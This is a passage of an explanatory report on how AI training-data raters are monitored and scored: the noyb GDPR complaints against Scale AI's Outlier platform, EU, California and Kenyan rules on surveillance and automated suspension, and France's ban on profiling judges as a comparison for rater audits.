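On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and that Scale AI's customers include Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that each complaint represents one worker. The complaints went to four national authorities because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

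The first allegation is that trackers, including some from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, run while people work. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes the evidence in two of the complaints. In the Dutch complaint, a record of a worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics services. The French complaint alleges that one such service, Fullstory, logged cursor activity and keyboard input and made network requests every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the filings mention up to 19 trackers. Reuters also reported that researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based group that studies platform work, found that the data could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session.

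The second allegation is that workers have to send identity documents and face video to a verification company, Persona, and that these checks are invasive and recur without explanation. The third is that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no answer. This should be the easiest allegation to check, since both sides should have the messages. It also matters for rater profiles, because raters can't correct mistakes in records they can't see.

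DiPLab and the security research collective Reversing.Works had published their own report, *Surveillance at scale*, on 15 October. According to Ciraolo's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), the report draws on 35 interviews and a technical analysis that identified 16 tracking tools, compared with 19 in the Reuters account. The two groups also claim that an automated system uses data on workers' performance and behaviour to assign tasks. If so, activity records could affect a rater's income even when nobody suspects fraud.

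The technical sample was small, covering 11 workers' browser traffic alongside 94 instruction manuals, according to *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT. Traffic records can show that a browser contacted LinkedIn, but not whether the worker had accepted cookies or what LinkedIn did with the data. Ciraolo also relays a claim that the tools send data to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Hetzscholdt's analysis notes that Persona lists these companies only as conditional subcontractors, which doesn't prove that any particular worker's documents reached them. The report by DiPLab and Reversing.Works isn't independent support for noyb's complaints, because both groups helped with them.

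Scale AI replied on 28 October that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", and that it discloses its data practices and requires consent for them. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately, and that workers switch on the screen recorder themselves. According to Popular AI, the company also denies selling workers' data or using it to train customers' models.

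The company's published policies disclose a good deal, including the face checks and the sharing of personal information with advertising networks. The stated purpose of that sharing is marketing, not fraud prevention or label quality. Popular AI reports that Scale AI doesn't rely on consent as its legal basis under the GDPR, according to its screen-monitoring notice. Workers who refuse monitoring can stay on Outlier, but can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

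All of these claims remain allegations. As of 3 November, Popular AI reported, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

### Unclear metrics, short deadlines and lost accounts

Raters in the United States have said they don't know how platforms score them. Communications Workers of America and TechEquity covered this in their survey of 160 workers, run between April and July 2025, and in interviews with 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for US data workers in general. The sample also included search raters and content writers, and about four in five respondents were employees, unlike the freelancers on Outlier.

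Only 14% said their employer had made the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, while half found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, said that "no one gave me straight answers on what was being collected". A worker at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, described a 97% accuracy target based on documents that didn't cover the range of AI responses workers had to rate. Careful people often agree on only about 73% of preference comparisons, so if accuracy means matching a reviewer on contested items, nobody could reach 97% by judging honestly.

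Reviewers can also be wrong. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business reported being marked down by a reviewer who lacked that expertise. The worker said managers often told people to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of dealing with an appeal. If managers do this, the mistaken score stays in the rater's record, and an auditor may later treat it as evidence of poor work.

Time limits give raters another reason to rush. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet an average time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. A worker at Telus, which also supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for going over. A former Outlier worker said that some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. Drawing on the European interviews, Ciraolo reports typical limits of about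 20 minutes on Outlier, with half pay for anyone who exceeded them.

Bonuses can add to the pressure. According to Bot Mutiny, Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab told Reuters that workers had described Outlier bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A rater who slept for eight hours would have less than five minutes per task. That could be enough for short items, but a rater near the end of the day would have little reason to read a long one carefully.

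In the US survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of the community guidelines and got what looked like a template reply from support. A manager eventually got the account restored, which led the worker to suspect that an automated system had flagged it by mistake.

Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told the researchers that platforms explain little about suspensions because they want to keep information from scammers. That is a fair reason to hide which items have known answers or exactly what triggers a fraud alert, but a weaker one for withholding the general grounds for a suspension. Unless honest raters know whether they were suspended for account sharing or for failing a quality check, they can't contest the charge or improve their work.

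## What data protection and labour law allows

The law restricts some records in a rater audit more than others. A company can usually defend counting how often a rater reverses a choice when shown the same item again, but estimating that rater's mood can be illegal even if nobody acts on the estimate. The rules also depend on where the rater works, and some protect only employees, although many raters are contractors.

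### Which raters the European rules cover

The GDPR protects contractors as well as employees. It applies to companies established in the EU, wherever their raters live, and to companies elsewhere that monitor people inside the EU. So it covers a French laboratory's records on a rater in Nairobi and a US vendor's records on a rater in Lyon, but usually not a US vendor's records on a rater in Nairobi.

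In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers, and the examiner's comments on them, are the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning fits a rater's labels and a reviewer's comments on them. Data protection law still covers a vendor's records when numbers replace the raters' names, if the vendor can match the numbers to the people.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, adds rules for companies that organise paid work for clients, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Outlier seems to fit this description. A laboratory that hires raters itself, for its own models, probably doesn't, because it has no outside client.

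The directive covers only raters who work in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so even a French platform has no duties under it towards a rater in Nairobi. Raters who work through a subcontractor must get the same protection as those the platform hires directly.

The directive's rules on data and automated decisions apply to contractors too, but its health and safety rules, which forbid platforms from using automated systems to put "undue pressure" on workers, cover only employees. A contractor whose tasks expire before anyone could read them properly therefore could not rely on that ban without showing that the platform is really their employer.

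The directive requires the law to presume an employment relationship where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Automated monitoring is one such fact, so a platform that logs keystrokes, times every item and suspends people for low activity is creating evidence that its contractors are employees. National law still determines how much control is enough.

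### Four countries met the deadline

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a count published the day after the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, cited in Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of it into effect. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft. France had said it would be late.

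The delay matters because a directive is binding on governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. For now, a rater in France has to rely on the GDPR and existing French law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive where they can. Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints about Outlier, only Italy met the deadline.

The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in adopting the new rules. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a different directive, which covers whistleblowers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to adopt the new rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". Even so, a platform with raters in several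 EU countries may face different rules in each for some time.

### A reason for each record

Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis for every use of personal data. Consent is a poor basis for monitoring, because a rater who could lose work by refusing isn't really free to refuse. A company can rely on its contract with the rater for data it needs to pay them, such as hours worked. For most audit records, the most likely basis is legitimate interests. To use it, the company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rater's rights don't outweigh it.

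Repeated items pass this test fairly easily. A developer needs to know whether its labels are reliable, and the rater is only doing more of the work they were hired for. Keystroke logs are much harder to defend as a check on quality, because known-answer items measure quality better. A company might more easily justify using some of this data to investigate fraud, but it would then have to limit the data to that purpose.

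The GDPR also requires data minimisation: a company may collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the company must first write an impact assessment describing the data, the need for it, the risks and the safeguards. The directive classes all automated monitoring on platforms as high-risk, so it always requires an assessment. The platform must also ask raters for their views and give the assessment to workers' representatives.

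A company assessing constant webcam monitoring, for example, would have to explain why occasional identity checks weren't enough to catch people who share accounts. Raters could point out problems the company had missed, such as a camera that also films their children.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

The best-known European case on detailed productivity data concerns Amazon's French warehouses. Employees there use handheld scanners to record each item they store, pick or pack, and Amazon used the scans to measure each person's productivity, inactivity and quality of work. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €32 million in December 2023.

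CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains its objections to three measures:

- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an item that an employee scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that people who scan too fast make mistakes.
- "Idle time" recorded any period of ten minutes or more without a scan.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

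The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed to monitor its warehouses closely, but found that these measures went too far. Employees might have to justify even a very short pause, and Amazon already had many other ways to check quality and safety. The CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all of each employee's measurements for 31 days. It considered weekly totals for each person sufficient for appraisals and training.

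Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026) summarises the ruling. The court found all three measures lawful because they were necessary for Amazon's legitimate interests and didn't intrude excessively on employees' privacy or working conditions. But it agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had broken the minimisation rule by keeping all the measures, without distinction, for 31 days and for a variety of purposes.

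The court's reasoning depended on how narrow the measures were, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. The speed flag covered only one kind of task and was meant to catch errors, not set a pace. The idle measure excluded short pauses and legally required breaks. The court understood the latency measure to cover only the minutes around scheduled breaks, which is narrower than the CNIL's description.

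A flag for labels that come too quickly is a lot like the speed flag. Flagging quick labels doesn't force anyone to work faster, so a platform has a fair chance of defending it, especially if the only consequence is that the rater gets some extra known-answer items.

The activity score that Salomons described, which counted mouse movement as work, is harder to defend. Software that checks for activity every ten seconds measures pauses 60 times more finely than Amazon's ten-minute threshold. An idle scanner is also much better evidence of someone having stopped work than a still mouse is, so a company would struggle to show that it needs such a score.

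Amazon lost because it couldn't explain why each measure had to stay on file for 31 days, so the ruling doesn't make 31 days a legal maximum. A developer looking for drift over ten weeks has a reason to keep weekly scores for ten weeks, but not necessarily every click and timestamp. It also needs to keep the answers behind a low score long enough for the rater to challenge the score. Under its policy, Invisible Technologies keeps some activity data for up to three years after a contractor leaves. That is about 35 times as long as Amazon's 31 days and would need a much stronger justification.

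### What raters can find out

Raters can ask for a copy of their data under the GDPR, and the company normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. The copy should include their labels, their reviewers' comments and any scores the company has calculated about them. The company can't withhold a score just because it is an estimate, since a database entry that lists a rater as 80% self-consistent is still information about that rater.

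Raters can also have inaccurate data corrected, within limits. In the Nowak case, the court said a candidate can't use this right to change wrong exam answers, because those answers accurately record what the candidate knew at the time. A rater who called Sydney the capital of Australia can't change that label either, but could demand a correction if the record contained someone else's answers.

Access requests create a problem for known-answer items, because raters who learn which items are tests can share the list. The GDPR allows a company to protect trade secrets and other people's rights, but not to use them to refuse a request entirely. In a 2025 credit-scoring case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy may have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides what to disclose. A company could reasonably give raters their scores and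 explain the method, but withhold the test items still in use.

The directive goes further and requires platforms to explain their systems without being asked. By a rater's first working day, a platform must tell them what it monitors, who receives the data, which factors influence decisions and how much each matters. It must also list the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. It must give candidates similar information before a screening test. Raters can take their ratings and reviews to another platform.

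These rules address the kind of unclear metrics that data workers complained about in the US survey. A platform could tell raters that it mixes in test items, that two failed tests in a row trigger a review, and that speed alone never triggers one, without revealing which items are tests.

### When software suspends a rater

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Uber drivers established in court that losing access to paid work is serious enough. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

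The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) emphasises that no human was involved at all. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the system. This happened from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice. The fine isn't final because Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

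A low score for agreement with other raters isn't very different from a low customer rating, and the same rule applies if software closes a rater's account because of either. The rule still applies if a person merely approves whatever the software recommends. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud, finding that staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions. A reviewer who handles 200 flagged raters in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to look at one long preference pair.

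Splitting the work between two companies doesn't avoid the rule either. In another 2023 case, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. If a laboratory calculates reliability scores and its vendor drops everyone below a cutoff, both companies may be responsible.

The European Union's platform directive is stricter than Article 22, because it requires a human to decide on every suspension or termination. Suppose software flags a rater who reversed 6 of 30 choices on repeated items. Where national law follows the directive, the platform should handle the case like this:

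1. A person with the training and authority to overrule the software examines the evidence and decides.
2. If that person suspends the rater, the platform gives written reasons no later than the day the suspension starts.
3. The rater can speak to a contact person and ask for a review. The platform must send a detailed written reply within two weeks of the request.
4. If the decision infringed the rater's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't.

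Under these deadlines, a rater who asks for a review on day 10 might not get an answer until day 24, even though the deadline for correcting an unlawful decision is day 14.

The directive excludes some self-employed people who sell to consumers from the rights to an explanation and review. That exception shouldn't affect most raters, whose work goes to AI companies. Breaches of the rules on data and automated decisions can be fined up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

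Human review can also prevent mistaken suspensions. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. A reviewer who knows that consistent raters sometimes fail a test by chance can order a second test before suspending anyone.

Unlike suspending a rater, giving their labels less weight in training has little effect on them if the weight changes only the reward model and they still get the same tasks and pay. If the platform later uses the same weight to distribute tasks, raters gain a right to an explanation. The company should therefore keep the two uses separate if it doesn't want a statistical adjustment to become a decision about someone's income.

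In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would reword Article 22 of the GDPR to make some automated decisions easier to justify. The Platform Work Directive's requirement of a human decision would still apply to platforms.

### Fatigue and mood

The directive forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process any data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state", even if the worker consents. The ban would rule out the system described earlier that assigns work according to raters' mood, even if the aim was to protect them.

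The directive doesn't specify whether fatigue is a psychological state. Physical tiredness isn't obviously one, but the mental tiredness of someone who has judged 300 answers might be. The directive also forbids platforms from inferring a worker's state of health. A platform that labels a rater "82% likely to be fatigued" is taking a real legal risk.

Recording errors by time of day is easier to defend, because a record such as "This rater got 6 of 30 known-answer items wrong in the last two hours" describes the work without inferring anything about the rater's mental state. A platform can go further by estimating the average rise in errors across the whole workforce and shortening everyone's shifts, without deciding who is tired.

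The same distinction applies to distressing content. A count of the messages about suicide a rater has read is a record of the job, but an estimate of how upset they are isn't. The directive's safety rules also require platforms that employ their raters to assess the psychological risks of their monitoring systems. They can do this by looking at workloads and talking to raters in confidence, without having software assess each person's mental state.

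Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Its introductory text excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue, and gives the example of a system that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

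The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's ban treat the way a person types as biometric data, so an AI system that infers frustration from a rater's typing rhythm would be illegal. A system that infers it from the words the rater types would fall outside the ban, but a platform that used one would still break the directive, which covers any personal data. The guidelines also interpret "workplace" broadly enough to include self-employed people. They interpret the safety exception narrowly, so protecting the quality of training data wouldn't qualify.

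The AI Act permits some fatigue detection that the directive may forbid. A laboratory that employs its own raters could have more freedom than a platform, but it would still need a lawful basis under the GDPR. It would probably struggle to justify inferring fatigue from webcam footage when regular breaks would be enough.

### Beliefs, private messages and faces

Preference labels can reveal what a rater thinks about politics or religion. The GDPR usually forbids companies from processing data about political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs without explicit consent or another specific exception. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that this rule also covers data that reveals such information indirectly.

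The directive bans platforms from processing personal data to infer these beliefs. Suppose a rater judges 50 pairs of answers about immigration. Each label is part of the work, and the platform has to store it. But if the platform combines the 50 labels into a score from −1 for left-wing to +1 for right-wing, it has inferred the rater's political opinions, even if it calls the score a "bias estimate".

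This limits how a platform can handle disagreement. Grouping raters by their answers, as suggested earlier, could in effect sort them by political views. A safer check would measure whether the pooled labels favour one side, without scoring individuals. A platform could also use only items on neutral subjects to check for careless work, since a wrong answer on those would not reveal the rater's politics.

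Screen recordings can also violate the directive, which prohibits platforms from processing data about private conversations or collecting data on people while they aren't working or offering to work. Letting raters switch the recorder on and off helps them avoid being recorded outside work, but it can still capture a private message that appears during a task.

The directive prohibits platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of stored faces, but it still seems to allow them to compare a rater's selfie with the photo on that rater's identity card. Because this comparison uses biometric data, it needs an exception under the GDPR, and a platform that relies on consent should offer another way to prove identity.

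### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if companies intend them to monitor or evaluate workers, allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits, or decide on promotion or termination. This category covers more than traditional employment. Companies that use such systems must assign competent people to oversee them, keep logs for at least six months and tell workers about the systems. People can also ask for an explanation of some decisions.

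Whether these duties apply to a rater audit depends partly on its method. A spreadsheet that counts matching answers isn't an AI system. A model trained to predict which raters are cheating probably is one, and a statistical method such as Dawid and Skene's is harder to classify. If an AI system profiles individuals, a company can't avoid the high-risk label by arguing that the system plays only a small part in decisions.

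These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company should confirm which date is in force before relying on the delay. The GDPR and the ban on inferring emotions apply in the meantime.

### California

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, lets residents who work for larger businesses, whether as employees or contractors, ask for their data and have errors corrected. New regulations under the Act cover software that replaces or largely replaces human judgment in decisions about hiring, pay, the allocation of work, suspension or dismissal, and they expressly include independent contractors. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

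A business must tell people before using such software and explain on request how it reached a decision about them. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Human involvement exempts a decision from these rules only if the person can interpret the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is useful for companies elsewhere because it would exclude a reviewer who just clicks "approve".

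The regulations also require a risk assessment before a business systematically observes workers to infer their performance or reliability, for example by logging keystrokes. A business may be able to justify in its assessment a practice that the EU directive would prohibit.

Two bills from the legislature's 2026 session address the workplace more directly. SB 947 concerns human review when employers use automated systems to discipline workers, and has an operative date of 1 July 2027. AB 1883 concerns workplace tools that collect data on emotional states or neural data (data from measuring nervous system activity). Few raters wear devices that record neural data, so the provisions on emotional states would matter more to them.

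Whether either bill covers freelance raters depends largely on whether its definition of a worker includes independent contractors. Before planning around either bill, a company should check the legislature's website for that definition and for whether the governor signed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, an earlier bill on automated decisions at work, in October 2025.

### Kenya

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR and protects contractors as well as employees. It covers companies based abroad if they process data about people in Kenya, so it can apply to a US platform with no office there. Companies need a lawful basis for processing data, must limit what they collect, and must assess high-risk processing in advance. Raters can see and correct their data. The Act treats biometric data and data about health, conscience and belief as sensitive.

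If a company uses only software to make a decision that significantly affects a rater, it must tell the rater in writing as soon as it reasonably can. The rater can then ask the company to reconsider or to make a new decision that doesn't rely only on software. This protects raters less than the EU directive does, because the company can suspend a rater before involving a human.

The penalties are also much lower. The regulator can fine a company up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The maximum for a company with a turnover of $1 billion is therefore about $39,000, compared with around $40 million under the GDPR.

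Kenya's Employment Act of 2007 also requires an employer who plans to dismiss an employee for poor performance to explain why and hear the employee's response first. A freelance rater can rely on this only by showing that they are really an employee. Clients may also face claims from workers they hire through a vendor. In 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators who had worked for the outsourcing company Sama to pursue a case against Meta in Kenyan courts, but it did not decide who should win.

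International law may eventually narrow the gap between countries. Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify the International Labour Organization's new treaty on platform work. The treaty would set minimum standards worldwide, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

### Permitted, conditional and barred

The EU column below is for raters who work for a platform in a country that has put the directive into effect. Elsewhere in the EU, the GDPR and the AI Act still apply. The California column leaves out SB 947 and AB 1883.

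| Record or use | European Union | California | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to repeated and known-answer items | Permitted, with notice | Permitted, with notice | Permitted, with notice |
| Error estimates for each rater | Conditional: impact assessment, access and limited retention | Conditional: notice and access | Conditional: lawful basis and access |
| Timestamps | Permitted for pay; conditional for speed checks | Permitted, with notice | Permitted for pay; conditional for speed checks |
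| Keystrokes and mouse movement | Conditional, and hard to justify as a check on quality | Conditional: risk assessment if used to infer performance | Conditional: must be necessary |
| Average fatigue across the workforce | Permitted, if the company can justify the data behind it | Permitted, with notice | Permitted, if the company can justify the data behind it |
| Fatigue inferred for one rater | Doubtful, possibly barred | Conditional: risk assessment if based on systematic observation | Conditional: sensitive if it reveals health |
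| Mood or emotions inferred by software | Barred | Conditional: notice, and often a risk assessment | Conditional: sensitive if it reveals health |
| Political or religious beliefs inferred from labels | Barred | Conditional: extra rules for religious beliefs | Conditional: belief is sensitive data |
| Suspension by software alone | Barred | Conditional from 2027: notice, explanation, and an opt-out or appeal | Conditional: written notice and reconsideration on request |

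## The French ban on profiling judges

Since 2019, anyone in France who uses published judgments to work out how a named judge tends to decide has risked prison. Most countries treat profiles of raters far less harshly. The ban doesn't protect raters, but the arguments about it are useful to anyone who audits them, because auditors face the same question of when measuring one person's judgment is harmful.

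### What Article 33 forbids

Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The French term for judges, *magistrats*, also includes prosecutors. The ban applies whether this is the purpose or only the effect of the reuse, so a company can break it without meaning to. It covers "real or supposed" practices, so an inaccurate profile is illegal too.

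As worded, the ban applies to journalists and academics as well as legal publishers, law firms and start-ups. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025). French criminal law generally lets courts fine companies up to five times as much as individuals, which would be €1.5 million.

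A start-up can still calculate the average compensation for unfair dismissal at a particular court, as long as it doesn't break the figure down by judge. But if one judge hears all the dismissal cases at a small court, the court's average is also that judge's average, even if the start-up never uses a name.

### From publishing every judgment to banning profiles

French courts used to publish only selected decisions. In October 2016, parliament required them to put all their decisions online for free, which will eventually mean about 2 million a year. Lawmakers added this requirement by amendment, without first studying its likely effects. The 2019 law then made courts hide the names of the parties but keep those of judges and clerks, unless a name would endanger someone's safety or privacy. With so many decisions and their judges' names in one place, software could easily count how often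 each judge ruled for one side.

A site called SupraLegem had already done something similar in 2016, when it compared how often individual administrative judges rejected foreigners' appeals against deportation. An official report on publishing judgments followed in 2017. According to *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, an account by pommedeterresautee, who worked on SupraLegem, the report warned that profiles would help people target judges and shop for a favourable court. It also cited pommedeterresautee's testimony that judges' names added nothing to the site's kind of analysis. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the site's best-known result, which depended on telling the judges apart.

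Deputies from President Macron's party added the ban and its penalties to the reform bill through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 1425*. The government then extended the ban to the clerks of commercial courts, who aren't civil servants, through *Amendement N° 800*.

### The Constitutional Council's reasoning

Opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which can review laws before they take effect, to strike down the ban. They argued that it violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial, because knowing more about how judges decide would make litigants more equal.

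The Council rejected this in decision 2019-778 DC of March 2019. It reasoned that parliament wanted to stop people from processing personal data to profile judges based on their rulings. Such profiles could lead to pressure on judges, or to litigants choosing their court strategically, and either could alter how justice works. The Council concluded that the ban didn't distinguish unjustifiably between litigants or upset the balance between the parties.

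The Council's reasoning takes up only two short paragraphs. The Council cited no case in which a profile had led to pressure or court-shopping, and didn't discuss whether a narrower rule, such as a ban on publishing rankings, would have been enough. It also answered only part of the equality argument. The ban treats litigants alike, since none of them may use the statistics, but the deputies also worried about two people with similar cases getting different results because they had different judges. A ban on comparing judges makes such differences harder to discover.

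### No known prosecutions, and a dispute over names

The 2025 report came from a working group led by Daniel Ludet, a retired judge, which heard from more than 60 people. It found no prosecutions under the ban. The group took this as a sign that the ban doesn't work, since people still profile judges quietly, starting with ordinary web searches, and French prosecutors can do little about profiling done from abroad. But it found that legal publishers and technology companies avoid such analysis. The ban has probably stopped companies from selling profiles openly in France without stopping law firms from keeping private notes.

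There was also little evidence of harm. The group found only one confirmed case in which publishing judgments online had led directly to someone confronting or threatening a judge. In that case, fellow holidaymakers had demanded that the judge explain rulings they had found online. Most threats came earlier, during the trial, when the judge's name was public anyway. The group still recommended, almost unanimously, that courts hide the names of all judges, clerks and lawyers in published decisions. Its proposed text also kept the profiling ban.

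Judges disagreed about whether courts should hide names. One of their unions, USM, called for courts to hide every name because of organised crime and attacks on court staff, and said Luxembourg does this (USM, 2025). With UNSA-SJ, it made the same request to the justice minister on behalf of clerks and judges (UNSA-SJ et USM, 2025). Another judges' union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, wanted to keep the names as a form of public accountability. Some lawyers added that people can't ask a biased judge to step aside unless they know who the judge is.

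The government then tried to hide the names through Article 10 of a criminal justice bill. In summer 2026, the National Assembly voted to delete the article, with support from parties that rarely agree. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), of a Communist-led group, warned in *Amendement N° 26* that well-funded companies could build their own databases while citizens and independent researchers lost access. Coulomme, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), of the radical left, appealed in *Amendement N° 340* to the principle that public officials must account to society. Josserand, Allisio and colleagues (2026), of the far right, argued in *Amendement N° 387* that people who deliver justice in the nation's name can't be anonymous.

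A joint committee of both chambers then negotiated the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026). LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the resulting law on 23 July. Joint committees can restore articles that one chamber has deleted, so anyone who needs the current rule on names should check the enacted law.

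### What comparing judges can reveal

The strongest objection to the ban is that profiles can expose unequal treatment. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analysed hundreds of thousands of US asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. Nationally, female judges granted asylum in about 54% of cases and male judges in about 37%.

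The differences also appeared earlier, when asylum officers interviewed applicants. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

Judges almost never decide the same case, so researchers can't compare their answers as an auditor can with raters who judge the same items. Researchers have to rely on courts assigning cases more or less at random, so that each judge gets a similar mix. Chance still produces some differences. If two judges each hear 50 cases and would grant half of them in the long run, each judge's actual rate will usually fall between about 36% and 64%. Rates of 5% and 88% are far too far apart to be explained by chance.

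The study is strong evidence that an applicant's chances depended on the judge, but it doesn't show which judge was right. A judge who grants 5% of applications might be too harsh, or one who grants 88% might be too generous. Estimates of rater severity also show how raters differ without showing which rater is right.

The Miami comparison would have been just as alarming if the researchers had called the two judges Judge A and Judge B, but they still had to know which judge had made each decision. In France, grouping judgments by judge probably counts as reusing identity data, even if the researcher publishes only codes instead of names. The ban therefore restricts research that could reveal unfairness without publicly identifying any judge. It might also cover a study like the one of Israeli parole boards, which had to account for differences between individual judges.

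### Other ways to measure judges

France evaluates its judges individually. The *Guide de l'évaluation de l'activité professionnelle des magistrats* (2024) traces this practice to a 1958 law and justifies it by the quality of justice and accountability to the public. The guide also quotes a European council of judges, which warns that evaluation must protect judges from improper influence by outsiders and other judges, and that quality is more than "productivity". Judges can contest an evaluation before the Commission d'avancement, which also deals with their promotion.

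France allows official evaluations of judges, to which the judge can respond, but bans profiles that outsiders build from published rulings. Other countries control access differently. According to the Ministère de la Justice, Germany generally leaves judges' names in its published decisions, but by one estimate it publishes only about 1% of all decisions. Spain publishes many more, but in a format that makes bulk analysis difficult.

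The United States is much more open about how individual judges work. Companies sell analyses of judges' rulings, and a research centre at Syracuse University publishes the asylum denial rates of named immigration judges. Twice a year, federal courts must also publish a list of each judge's motions that have been pending for more than six months. Miguel de Figueiredo, Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman reported in 2020 that judges decide many more motions just before each deadline. These judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so the embarrassment of being listed seems to be enough to change their behaviour.

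Some US bodies give judges their figures privately. Utah's evaluation commission gives judges a midterm report to help them improve, then publishes an evaluation before voters decide whether to keep them. The Social Security Administration has a tool called "How MI Doing?" that shows disability judges why a review body sent their decisions back and links to relevant training. Federal law bars the agency from giving these judges performance ratings, so the tool gives feedback without rating them. The CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, also supports giving judges more detailed figures that only they can use.

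### How far the comparison with raters holds

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the French ban and rater audits, so the argument here is original and no research directly supports it. The argument depends on four differences between judges and raters.

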